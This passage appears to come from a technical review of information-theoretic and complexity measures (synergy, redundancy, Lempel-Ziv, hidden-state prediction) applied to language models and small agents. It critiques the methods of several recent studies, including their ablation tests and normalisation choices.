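In Ugail and Howard's study, the model would have to read a fixed text instead of writing its own, which would also remove the main weakness of their design.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, included a check on training. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert modules, which are parts of a layer that process only some of the tokens, instead of heads. For each pair of units, they estimated redundancy, which is information that either unit provides alone, and synergy, which is information that only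 the two together provide. For example, finding out whether two tossed coins match requires looking at both.

Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In saved copies of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. However, the team ranked the units and rescaled the layer averages to run from 0 to 1, so the result shows where synergy is concentrated but not how much there is.

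Their damage test also avoids the problem in the GPT-2 study. They switched off units and compared the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's on text the intact model had written. Switching off the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more than switching off units in random order.

Rotating a vector's coordinates doesn't change its length, so these results pass the rotation test automatically. Mixing a head's values in other ways could change the length, even though matching changes to the weights applied to those values would keep the model's output the same. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the length a simplification. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that they analysed pairs of heads because a full decomposition over all units is intractable, so the analysis could miss synergy among three or more heads.

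### LZ after a pulse of noise

The closest work to measuring LZ on a language model's activations used much smaller networks. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained agents to do memory tasks in a simple grid world. Some had a "workspace", a small shared memory modelled on global workspace theory. Following the logic of PCI, Phua added a pulse of noise, recorded the resulting activity, binarized it and compressed it with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm.

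Over 20 training runs of each type, the workspace agents averaged 0.33, compared with 0.78 for agents with an ordinary recurrent memory and 0.84 for agents with no memory. The workspace agents should have scored highest if integration raised the score. Phua suggests that the shared memory makes the rest of the activity more redundant, and warns against applying PCI-style measures to artificial agents without testing them first.

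The design of the workspace may explain much of the difference. Each slot holds its contents until the agent overwrites them, so successive states often repeat and compress well. The other agents have no workspace, so their scores must be computed from a different observable. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether integration raises or lowers LZ, but it shows how strongly an engineering choice can affect the score.

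A measure designed for language models could avoid one of LZ's main drawbacks. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) measures how hard it is for a model to predict its own future hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its output. An added layer compresses these states to keep only information likely to help predict later tokens. The measure was higher for more complex tasks, and it helped predict the complexity of artificial languages even after accounting for the model's next-token errors.

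This measure tracks the complexity of what the model has to work out from the text, not the entropy rate of the model's activations. It should be low for random text, where nothing helps to predict what comes next, whereas LZ is highest for white noise. Its scale depends on the size of the hidden state, so its values can't be compared directly between models either.
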